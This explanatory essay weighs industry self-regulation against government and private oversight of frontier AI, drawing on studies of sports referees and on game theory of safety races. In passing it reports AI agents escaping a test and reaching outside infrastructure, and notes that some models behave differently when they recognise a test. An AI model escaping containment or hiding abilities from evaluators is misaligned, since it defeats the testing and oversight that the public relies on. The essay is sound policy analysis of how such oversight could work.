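# Industry self-regulation and government referees for AI safety: the case for and against a neutral oversight body

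## The referee comparison and the bodies it is applied to

Companies, politicians and scholars disagree about who should enforce safety on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The candidates are the companies that build the models, a body that those companies set up together, private auditors under government licence, a national agency, and some form of international forum. The dangers at issue go well beyond wrong answers from a chatbot. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, names four in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and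 reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

Supporters of an outside overseer often compare it to a referee in sport. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and had founded the AI company xAI a few months earlier, did so on 13 September 2023 after a closed US Senate forum on AI. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* quotes him telling reporters that it was "important for us to have a referee" and that games are better when someone makes sure the players obey the rules and play fairly. Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* reports that he gave similar reasons for wanting an AI regulator, saying companies should act safely and in the interest of the general public.

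The forum produced only broad agreement. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. All of them raised their hands, but they did not have to say which role. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Senator Josh Hawley, who had a licensing bill of his own and did not attend, complained that executives support regulation in general but resist each specific proposal. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the industry, estimated the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could speak for the public.

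Musk's idea of the referee was also unsettled. In Washington he expected an independent agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, or the Federal Communications Commission. He thought Congress was "not yet" ready, and described a process in which a group first studies the situation, then proposes rules, hears objections from industry and reaches a consensus that becomes law. Seven weeks later, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, he proposed something much weaker, a "third-party referee" that could observe the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm", William James reported for Reuters. He added that he did not know what the fair rules would be, and that insight had to come before oversight.

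The Bletchley observer could be the first stage of the agency Musk foresaw in Washington. On its own it would be a strange referee, because it could report violations but not penalise them. In July 2026 Musk joined the praise for a third kind of body, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, which The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* also called a referee. The word has thus been used for an observer without powers, a federal agency, and a private organisation funded by the firms it polices.

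### Five jobs

The word "referee" can describe such different bodies because a referee does several jobs, or has others do them out of sight. Five of these jobs matter for AI.

- Setting or interpreting the rules. In most sports a federation writes the rules and the referee applies them, with some judgement at the edges. Much of the rulebook for AI does not exist yet, so whoever applies it will probably write a good part of it too.
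- Seeing what happens. A referee stands on the pitch. Developers train frontier models inside data centres, where outsiders see little.
- Being chosen and paid. The teams in a match do not hire the referee for the afternoon. A company that hires its own auditor can also decline to hire the same one again.
- Imposing penalties. These run from a public warning, through fines, to an order that keeps a model off the market.
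- Answering for decisions. Someone has to hear the complaint when the overseer misses a danger, and also when it stops a model that was safe.

No single body has to do all five. Biometric Update describes a division of work that was taking shape in late 2026: the United Nations offers a place to coordinate, international standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments make and enforce the law, and independent evaluators check compliance. Some questions remain open, including who has the power to enforce.

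### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, but people disagree about where the frontier begins. Amodei would draw the line at a quantity of computing power. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have the overseer pick a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), update them regularly, and count every model above certain scores as frontier. An inspector can apply a computing threshold before any test begins, but benchmarks track more closely what a model can do. The choice matters commercially because it determines which companies have a referee.

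Self-regulation is when an industry or company sets and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. A supermarket regulates itself when it promises refunds beyond what the law requires and judges the claims itself. The closest equivalent in AI is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by its members, that makes and enforces rules for them, sometimes under a government agency. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US federal agency.

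Under co-regulation, government sets the goals or approves the rules, and private bodies do much of the detailed work. Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars works this way. The state sets the test and authorises private garages to carry it out. A regulator in the ordinary sense is a public body with legal power over an activity, such as a food safety agency that can close a dirty restaurant.

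The distinctions between these terms are blurry. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, but SEC oversight brings it close to co-regulation. Without the SEC, it would be an association that polices its own members. This matters when reading news about AI, because people compare plans both with and without government oversight to FINRA. Hassabis wrote about a federally overseen body. According to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies now plan to found one without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

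### The arrangements on offer in late 2026

By the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers had each published a plan, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* set the three side by side that July:

- Amodei's model is the FAA: a federal agency that could block a release from the start.
- Hassabis's model is FINRA: a standards body under federal oversight, with industry money and voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory.
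- Sam Altman of OpenAI looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to models and markets as leverage.

All three want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and none wants heavy rules for the rest of the industry. According to Axios, they disagree about whether the government should be the sole final referee. The analogies make the gap look wider than it is. Amodei's essay allows private organisations to do the testing if government authorises and inspects them. In an article summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards alongside the IAEA.

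Two further arrangements fall outside that comparison. One leaves the work with each company. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that commits every developer to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. According to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have since promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and the White House expects the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this approach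 avoids the usual faults of licensing because companies stay free to choose an auditor without a government licence, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might still punish a company that breaks a public promise.

The other arrangement comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. On 18 November he released an expert panel's recommendations, which would go further. Under these, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It would also license the auditors, consider assigning them to developers, and have the power to order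 an emergency shutdown, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

The table shows who would do each of the five jobs under each arrangement. For the standards body, it follows Hassabis's proposal and notes where SAFA differs.

| Arrangement | Sets the rules | Sees what happens | Chosen and paid by | Can impose | Answers to | Prominent supporter |
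|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, with the White House accord | Each developer | Internal team and an outside auditor | The developer, which picks its auditor | Nothing under the accord; perhaps FTC action over broken promises | A committee of the developer's own board | Donald Trump |
| Industry standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories, up to 30 days before release | Mostly industry money; board to include independent experts and open-source representatives | Nothing at first; later, exclusion from the US market | A federal overseer (under SAFA, none) | Demis Hassabis |
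| Licensed private auditors | The state | Auditors, from training to deployment | Developers pay; the state licenses and might assign | Emergency shutdown by the state; loss of licence for poor auditors | Auditors to the state, the state to voters and courts | Gavin Newsom |
| Federal agency | Federal law, for four named risks | The agency, or private testers with its authorisation | Government employs or authorises the testers | A block on a release, or its reversal | Congress and the courts | Dario Amodei |
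| International forum | Governments and independent experts | The forum's experts; their access left open | Left open | Loss of access to models and markets | Left open | Sam Altman |

The private arrangements depend on the state for their strongest penalty, because only a government can close the US market to a model that a standards body has failed. The column on who answers for decisions has the least detail. Supporters of each plan have thought more about how to catch a dangerous model than about what a developer or a member of the public could do about a bad ruling.

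Much of what the table lists exists only on paper. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose comparison Biometric Update cites, finds binding duties in California law and the European Union's AI Act but only a voluntary process at the US federal level. The founders of SAFA hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. International commitments have no enforcer. On 9 November 2026, six governments, including those of France and Canada, and a group of developers backed a declaration in Paris that provides for some independent testing and for shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* puts the number of companies at ten, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) puts the number at seven,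 and found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement.

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. King Charles III presented a set of principles on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attending. Those principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

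### Three meanings of neutral

Nearly everyone in this debate wants the overseer to be neutral, and they often mean different things by it.

In the sense closest to sport, a neutral overseer treats all competitors alike, whether Google or a start-up. Equal rules may not be enough to achieve this. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers (those who publish their models for anyone to use) would find the process much harder. Critics call the likely result regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, or whoever appoints it, instead of the public.

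An overseer can also be neutral between the industry and the public. A standards body might treat every developer fairly and still go easy on all of them, because they all pay for it. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on his board. The open-source seats guard against bias between companies. The experts may help with bias towards the industry as a whole, but he mentions no seat for consumers or the public. Government bodies can lack this kind of neutrality too. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is closer to a coach than a referee, because its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in the technology.

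Neutrality between political parties is a separate matter. A federal agency that takes no money from developers could still favour companies on good terms with the president, so Amodei asks that any power to block a model come with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The same worry applies to a state. Newsom accuses Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, and many expect Newsom to run for president, so if California ordered a developer friendly with the White House to shut down, the order would look partisan whatever the evidence. A private auditor with no party ties would avoid that suspicion, but if it depends on developers for its next contract, the public has reason to doubt its independence from them.

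## What studies of sport show about referees, and where AI differs

Sport is a good place to check some of these doubts, because its officials make thousands of decisions in public, nearly all of them recorded. Economists took an interest in the 1980s because they wanted to know whether more police lead to less crime. This was hard to tell from ordinary statistics, because cities tend to hire more officers where crime is already high. Sports leagues add referees for other reasons, such as a faster game or a new international standard, so an economist can treat players as potential offenders and officials as police, and see what happens when the number of officials changes.

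These studies draw on Gary Becker's 1968 theory that people decide whether to commit an offence by weighing the gain against the punishment and the likelihood of conviction. A company tempted to cut a safety test short could reason the same way, so results from basketball and hockey have some bearing on AI.

### Extra officials and the players' conduct

Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison published the first of these studies in 1984. They studied the annual basketball tournament of the Atlantic Coast Conference, a group of American university teams, which went from two officials to three in 1979. Their data ran from 1954 to 1983, and they allowed for differences in scoring, shooting accuracy, height and experience. Games over the whole period averaged 52.2 fouls, and the third official was associated with a 34% drop in fouls called. Upsets also became rarer, which the two economists took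 as a sign that the officiating had improved, though the statistical support for the drop in upsets was weak.

The 34% figure is disputed. Hutchinson and Yates (2007), in *Crime on the Court*, pointed out a data-coding error. McCormick and Tollison (2007), in *Crime on the Court, Another Look*, replied that the corrected data still showed an effect. Kawashima (2012), in *The Effect of Additional Police Force on Crime Rate*, reviews the dispute and adds that Hutchinson and Yates had found no effect in a 2006 working paper that included later tournaments and box scores. A third official may well have reduced fouls in that tournament, but the size of the reduction remains unsettled.

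The National Hockey League (NHL) ran something closer to a real trial. In the 1998–99 season, it put a second referee on the ice in about a fifth of its games, chosen at random. Only referees can call penalties in hockey (Allen 2002), so this doubled the number of officials who could punish players. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little evidence that players offended less. He argues that the second referee hardly changed the probability of punishment, so the trial was a poor test of whether punishment deters.

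The basketball and hockey results can be reconciled by separating the fouls officials record from the fouls players commit. Say that players commit F fouls in a game and officials catch a share p of them, so the score sheet shows p × F. Adding an official raises p, which economists call the monitoring effect. If players notice and commit fewer fouls, F falls, which economists call the deterrence effect. The two effects push the recorded number in opposite directions. If players commit 100 fouls and officials catch half, the sheet shows 50. If a new official raises the share caught to 60%, players have to cut their fouls by more than a sixth before the recorded number falls. A 34% drop in recorded fouls, like the one in the original basketball study, would then mean that players had cut the real number by about 45%. In hockey, p barely changed, so players had little reason to foul less.

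The gap may also exist partly because basketball players knew the third official would stay, whereas hockey players in 1998–99 had a second referee only in some games. The hockey trial has the better design because the league assigned the extra referee at random. The basketball study compares one tournament before and after 1979, so other changes from those years could affect its result.

In *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, Heckelman and Yates (2003) used data from the following season to estimate the number of infractions committed separately from the number of penalties called. They found that adding referees increased enforcement but did not significantly deter infractions. They concluded that players may break rules on impulse, without the calculation that Becker's theory requires.

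Over a longer period the NHL did become somewhat cleaner. *Wherein Lies the Benefit of the Second Referee in the NHL?* links the second referee to less fighting, fewer penalty minutes and more scoring over two seasons. *Learning to play nice* (2005) attributes the fall in penalty minutes largely to teams selecting different players, a kind of deterrence that a trial within one season would miss. But nearly all the players polled for Sports Illustrated's *Go Back to the One-Ref System* (2004) thought obstruction was as rampant as ever, and they complained that standards varied greatly from one official to the next.

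American college football, which moved from seven officials to eight between 2013 and 2015, provides evidence of both better detection and some deterrence. As the game sped up, seven-person crews had trouble getting into position and missed fouls. Kitchens, Makofske and Wang (2019), in *“Crime” on the Field*, studied the conference that moved first and found that recorded penalties rose. Janhuba and Čechová (2017), in *Criminals on the Field*, extended the work to the whole top division and found that the rise came mainly from fouls in the area the new official watched. They found signs of deterrence only where the punishment was severe or where the teams were good enough to adapt.

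They also describe a change in the professional game which shows that officials' positions can matter as much as their number. The National Football League (NFL) kept seven officials but moved one of them, the umpire, from behind the defence to behind the offence, mainly for his own safety. Penalties against the offence rose by 14% and penalties against the defence fell by 17%.

Kawashima's own study covers Japanese women's basketball, where only the upper division switched to three referees in 2010–11. A comparison of the two divisions before and after the switch found no significant change in fouls. A second method, meant to allow for unobserved differences between players, did find a fall, but it estimated that one more referee removed over nine-tenths of all fouls, which is hard to believe.

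An overseer of AI will face the same difficulty in counting violations. If reported violations rise in its first year, the companies may be behaving worse, or the overseer may be detecting more of the misconduct that was already happening.

### Neutral officials

Cricket provides the best evidence on neutrality, because the sport introduced neutral umpires in two steps. Until 1994, both on-field umpires in a Test match, which is played between two national teams, came from the home country. The International Cricket Council, the sport's governing body, then required one neutral umpire, and from 2002 two. These umpires decide whether a batsman is out "leg before wicket" (LBW), which means that his leg stopped a ball that would otherwise have hit the stumps. They have a few seconds to judge where the ball would have gone.

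Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2015), in *Home bias in officiating*, collected 1,000 Tests played between 1986 and 2012. The average number of LBW decisions per innings shows the pattern:

| Umpires | Against the home team | Against the visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the home country | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| One home, one neutral | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Two neutral | 1.46 | 1.47 |

A home team may bat better on pitches it knows, but that advantage should stay about the same whoever is umpiring. The study therefore attributes the change between the rows to the umpires. Its statistical model, which allows for team strength and other differences, puts the home team's benefit from two home umpires at about 19% fewer LBWs, or roughly one dismissal every three or four innings. One neutral umpire halved that benefit, and with two it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

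They also tried to find out why home umpires were biased. Crowds are usually largest in the first days of a Test, so bias caused by crowd noise should appear early. But the bias was significant only in the last two innings, when fewer people are watching and a single decision has more effect on the result. They concluded that the umpires favoured their own side, consciously or not.

An earlier study by T. J. Ringrose found no significant effect of neutral umpires, but it had data from only the first years of neutral umpiring and measured LBWs as a share of all dismissals. When Sacheti and colleagues used that measure, their result also lost its significance. They argue that the measure hides bias, because an umpire who spares the home batsmen lowers both the number of LBWs and the total number of dismissals. A separate working paper supports them. According to The Hindu's *Does the presence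 of neutral umpires mitigate bias in cricket?*, the paper covers almost 110,000 decisions since 1877 and found that panels with one neutral umpire gave 14% more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23% fewer against the visitors.

Cricket changed who employed its umpires as well as which countries they came from, so part of the improvement after 2002 may come from the new employer. Each country's board used to appoint the umpires. Since 2002 they have come from an elite panel whose members the international council pays and can drop, and in 2004 it did not renew the contracts of three of the original eight. Winter sports also suggest that it matters who chooses the officials. Judges in both ski jumping and figure skating give higher marks to their compatriots, the economist Eric Zitzewitz explains in Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014), but the international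 ski jumping federation selects the least biased judges, while the national skating federations select the most biased.

Neutral officials can still give way to pressure. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) studied the time that Spanish football referees add for stoppages at the end of a match. The rules leave the amount to the referee, and many do not time the interruptions, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?* Over 750 matches, referees added less time to close games when the home team led and more when it trailed, but showed no such bias when the game was not close. Sportingintelligence puts the average at barely two minutes when the home side was one goal up. The bias changed when the rewards for winning rose, and it varied with the size and make-up of the crowd, so the paper attributes it to the referees' wish to please the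 crowd.

The effect also appears in more recent data, but it is small. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024) covers ten seasons in the five biggest European leagues and finds an average difference of 13 seconds in games with a one-goal margin. It suggests that the host club, as well as its supporters, may put pressure on the referee. A club has reasons and means to influence officials that a crowd lacks. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI company will also be a guest there, and may face similar pressure from the company.

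Sacheti and colleagues contrast their cricket result with *Favoritism and Referee Bias in European Soccer*, which found that home bias persisted in the Champions League even though its referees came from neutral countries. They suggest that football referees make more frequent decisions, under more immediate pressure, than cricket umpires. If that is right, appointing a neutral referee removes loyalty to one side but does little to reduce pressure during the match.

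Referees may also become more lenient toward teams they know well. NHL referees gave a team nearly one penalty minute fewer per game for each additional season of experience with that team, according to Northeastern University's *NHL referees don’t hate your favorite team*. The teams may instead have learned what a particular referee will punish and avoided doing it. Researchers have used hockey to study regulatory capture because the games are public, while most dealings between regulators and companies take place behind closed doors, according to *Examining Regulatory Capture*.

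Money can also distort decisions without any official taking a bribe. UTEP's *Research Spotlight* (2026) describes a study of more than 13,000 NFL penalty calls from 2015 to 2023, led by Spencer Barnes of the University of Texas at El Paso. In the playoffs, calls favoured the Kansas City Chiefs, a team with very large television audiences. The researchers found no such pattern for Tom Brady's New England Patriots or other recent contenders. According to UTEP, Barnes suggested that the league's worries about falling ratings may explain the pattern. One team's playoff games are weak evidence of motive, but an industry-funded AI body should still take the possibility seriously, because a few large members would provide most of its funding.

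### Watching the referee

When a baseball batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch was a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found in *Strike Three* that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity from their own. The useful finding for AI is that this bias appeared in ballparks without a computerised system to monitor the umpires' calls, at poorly attended games, and on pitches that could not decide the batter's turn. SMU, a university in Texas, reports that in the unmonitored parks the pattern held for white, Hispanic and black umpires and pitchers alike. When pitchers expected bias, they threw pitches that left the umpire less to judge, so the harm went beyond the calls.

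Later work has complicated this finding too. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two re-examinations that covered longer periods and millions of pitches, and *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how results can depend on the data set, the statistical specification, the period and how researchers classify race. In basketball, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that professional referees called more fouls against players of another race, even though the league already monitored its referees constantly and gave them feedback. An employer's private reviews may be less effective than a machine that checks each call, or monitoring may have less effect than the baseball study suggests.

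Figure skating tried the reverse after the 2002 Winter Olympics, where five judges allegedly agreed to rank a Russian pair first in return for high marks in other events. The International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that a judge could no longer prove to a partner that he had kept his side of a deal. But outsiders could no longer check the judges either. Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reform. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* puts the increase at about 20%, which was not statistically significant. Secrecy did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

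Zitzewitz also questions throwing out skating marks that are far from the rest of the panel's. He thinks this discards information and makes vote trading easier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*. A panel of AI evaluators that published only its agreed verdict would have the same two problems, because outsiders could not see who had disagreed or why.

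### Sports without referees

Some sports are played mostly without a referee. In ultimate, a team game with a flying disc, the players call their own fouls. If the other side disputes a call, the disc usually goes back to the thrower and play resumes. Under the rules, players should put fair play before winning, a principle called the spirit of the game. Golfers add penalty strokes to their own scores, and a fellow competitor usually keeps the card. Bobby Jones called a penalty on himself at the 1925 US Open for a tiny movement of the ball, finished in a tie and lost the playoff.

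The case for letting AI companies police themselves would look a lot like this, so it matters what makes self-policing work in ultimate. Most games involve little money. The fouled player feels the contact, and the players nearby see it. Teams meet repeatedly, and a reputation for cheating stays with a player. Newcomers also learn the norms along with the rules. The professional ultimate league in North America, which has paying spectators and paid players, uses referees. Golf has kept its custom of self-policing despite large prizes, but its top tournaments have television cameras and rules officials on the course. It is also hard to say how well self-policing works in either sport, since nobody can count the fouls that players don't report.

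Frontier AI companies partly meet two of these conditions. There are few of them, so they deal with one another constantly, and many of their researchers talk about risk in the same terms and share some sense of what a responsible test involves. But the stakes are enormous, and rivals cannot see most of what happens inside a competitor's data centre. Norms tend to weaken in such conditions, even among people who believe in them. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, hockey players went without helmets while privately favouring a rule that everyone wear one.

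### How much carries over to AI

The rules of basketball define a foul before the game starts, but whoever tests frontier models will have to decide what to test for, how long to spend on it and what score is safe enough. The sports studies suggest that bias would enter through these decisions. Cricket umpires favoured their countrymen on LBWs and Spanish referees favoured home teams on stoppage time. Both decisions left them plenty of discretion, and an AI overseer would have more. Under Hassabis's plan, for example, someone will have to decide how much of the 30-day window a test needs, much as a referee decides how much stoppage time to add. Publishing thresholds before the test and fixing the testing period would reduce that discretion.

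Violations are harder to see in AI than in sport. A foul usually happens in front of somebody, while a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until a tester asks the right question, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Outsiders will therefore catch only a small share of violations at first. Levitt's finding applies here too. If an additional auditor reads the same company summaries as the existing one, the chance of catching a violation barely rises and companies have no reason to change. Moving the NFL umpire increased detection more than that, without extra staff. The equivalent for AI would be a tester with access during training, before the company has chosen what to show.

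Deterrence also assumes that offenders know what they are doing. A company knows when it skips a test or hides a result, so a higher chance of being caught should discourage it. But nobody at OpenAI chose to let agents escape from a test in July 2026. Such accidents resemble the impulsive fouls that Heckelman and Yates thought a second referee could not prevent, and better containment would prevent more of them than fines would.

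Outsiders should still check an AI overseer for bias, but they would need a different method. It took 1,000 cricket Tests to establish that home umpires spared their own team one dismissal every few innings, and the baseball researchers had whole seasons of pitches. Leading AI developers release only a few major models a year, which would give too few rulings to detect a modest bias towards Google or against a start-up statistically. Outsiders would have to judge the rulings one at a time, which they could do only if the overseer published its reasons, its evidence and any dissent.

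At worst, a bad call in sport also loses a team a championship, and the teams meet again next season. Some AI mistakes can be corrected too, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and release a repaired version. But it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or undo an attack carried out with it. Referees mostly punish fouls after they happen, which is tolerable when there is always another match. For the gravest AI risks, the overseer has to act before release, and studies of penalties given afterwards provide no evidence of how well an official would do this.

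Sport and AI differ most in who gets hurt when refereeing fails. American clubs control their leagues, and the leagues hire the referees, so the referees whom politicians hold up as a model of independence in practice work for an industry body. This is tolerable because the clubs have opposing interests, so if an official favours one club, another loses and complains. AI companies also compete fiercely, but an easy test could suit all of them at once. A dangerous model would mostly hurt people outside the industry, who, unlike a fouled player, may not find out until much later that anyone broke a rule.

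## Why companies may break a rule they all want

In 1969 a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a player for the Boston Bruins, and Newsweek looked into why professionals still skated without helmets. Bobby Hull, a star in Chicago, blamed vanity. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One admitted that going without was foolish but said he did it because the other players did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. Don Awrey, another Boston player, announced that he would wear one from then on. Thomas Schelling retold the story in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) and noted that Awrey didn't. According to a Taipei Times column (2005) on Schelling's later work, players who skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots.

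These players were being consistent. A player choosing only for himself leaves his helmet off because that gives him a small edge whatever the others do, but he votes for a rule that covers everybody because it makes him safer without putting him at a disadvantage. Schelling called the effect of one person's choice on others an externality, and in his paper he examines what happens when self-interest leads people to ignore it.

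A rule also changes what a choice signals. Schelling pointed out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a company that delays a model on its own may look to investors as if it has fallen behind, but a delay that applies to every company doesn't give that impression.

### Two companies and one test

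Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a frontier model. Each can test its model thoroughly or cut testing short to launch sooner. The table shows illustrative payoffs for each company, with A's first.

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between safety testing and cutting it. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by cutting, because it launches earlier and wins some of B's customers. If B cuts, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by cutting. Either way A earns 1 more by cutting, so it cuts, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, when both could have had 3. A promise made beforehand doesn't help much, since each company still gains 1 by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

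A referee can make cutting less attractive. Let p be the probability that the referee catches a company that cuts, and f the penalty, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A company still gains 1 by cutting, but its average penalty is p × f, so testing becomes the better choice when p × f exceeds 1. If the referee catches one offender in four, f must exceed 4, which is more than a company earns even in its best outcome. At one in two, any penalty above 2 is enough. At one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20, which a company may be unable to pay, so heavier penalties can make up for weak detection only to a point.

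Detection without a penalty also fails, because p × f is 0 when the penalty f is 0. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes this criticism of Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators at Anthropic and bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is mostly right, though f can include more than fines. If an evaluator publishes its findings and customers leave, that loss is also a penalty.

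### When companies can manage without a referee

Frontier developers release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each company tests thoroughly until the other cuts its testing, then cuts its own in every later round. A company that cuts its testing first earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every round after it.

Whether this deters cheating depends on how much a company cares about the future. Let w be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the current one. If w is 0.8, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.8 today if it comes next round, 0.64 if it comes the round after, and so on. The losses from cheating add up to w + w² + w³ and so on, which equals w ÷ (1 − w). This sum is at least 1, the gain from cheating, when w is at least one half, so companies that give the next round at least that much weight can keep the rule by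 themselves.

They can do so only if they notice cheating. If a company notices only one in four of the tests its rival cuts, the rival's expected loss from cheating shrinks to a quarter, and w has to be at least 0.8. Schelling contrasted choices that everyone can see, such as resigning in protest, with choices that may be impossible to reveal, such as whether someone has fouled a public pond. A helmet is easy to see, but safety testing is closer to the pond example, because a rival reading a published summary can't easily tell whether staff spent three weeks or three days on the tests.

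Retaliation is also a poor punishment here. A company punishes its rival by cutting its own safety testing, which puts the public at risk. A company that wrongly suspects its rival of cheating will do the same damage by permanently cutting its testing. Companies could agree to retaliate for a few rounds and then return to testing, which would limit the harm but also deter less. A fine from a referee punishes the cheat without making anyone else's model more dangerous.

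Cooperation is harder among more than two companies, though how much harder depends on what they are trying to do together. Schelling asked how many people must cooperate before they gain from it even if everyone else refuses. A few shipowners can gain by sharing the cost of a lighthouse, even if other ships use the light for free. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, those who hold back gain nothing, however many of them there are. Shared research into better safety tests resembles the lighthouse. An agreement to slow down is more like a whaling quota, because one large company outside it can take the customers the others give up.

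### A race with one winner

The weight w also depends on whether there will be a next round worth competing in. Suppose a company would normally put a weight of 0.8 on the next round, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the race will still be open by then. Its weight falls to 0.4, which is below one half, so it cuts its testing.

Companies have some reason to think this way, because a model that helps to build its successor could turn a small lead into a lasting one. Politicians encourage the idea. Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that nothing else would matter, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

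Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Each team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe win at 1. The value it places on another team's safe win falls from 1 when there is no enmity between the teams to 0, the same as a disaster, when there is full enmity.

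Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Under full enmity, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2, because the other team would undercut anything higher. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If enmity is half as strong, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. The other team could still win by dropping its own safety below 0.2, but it would then face a more than 80% chance of disaster, and it does at least as well by letting the safer team win. In this two-team case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Anthropic's policy moved closer to this pattern in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and made a pause depend on its lead over competitors.

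Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for openness, because companies need to see each other's testing in order to cooperate, but seeing each other's progress can make them more reckless. An overseer could help by reporting whether each company has completed its tests without revealing how capable its next model is.

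The model assumes a single finish line, and nobody knows whether AI development has one. If the leading companies keep overtaking each other for years, the repeated game describes their situation better, and cooperation is more likely.

### The people who are not playing

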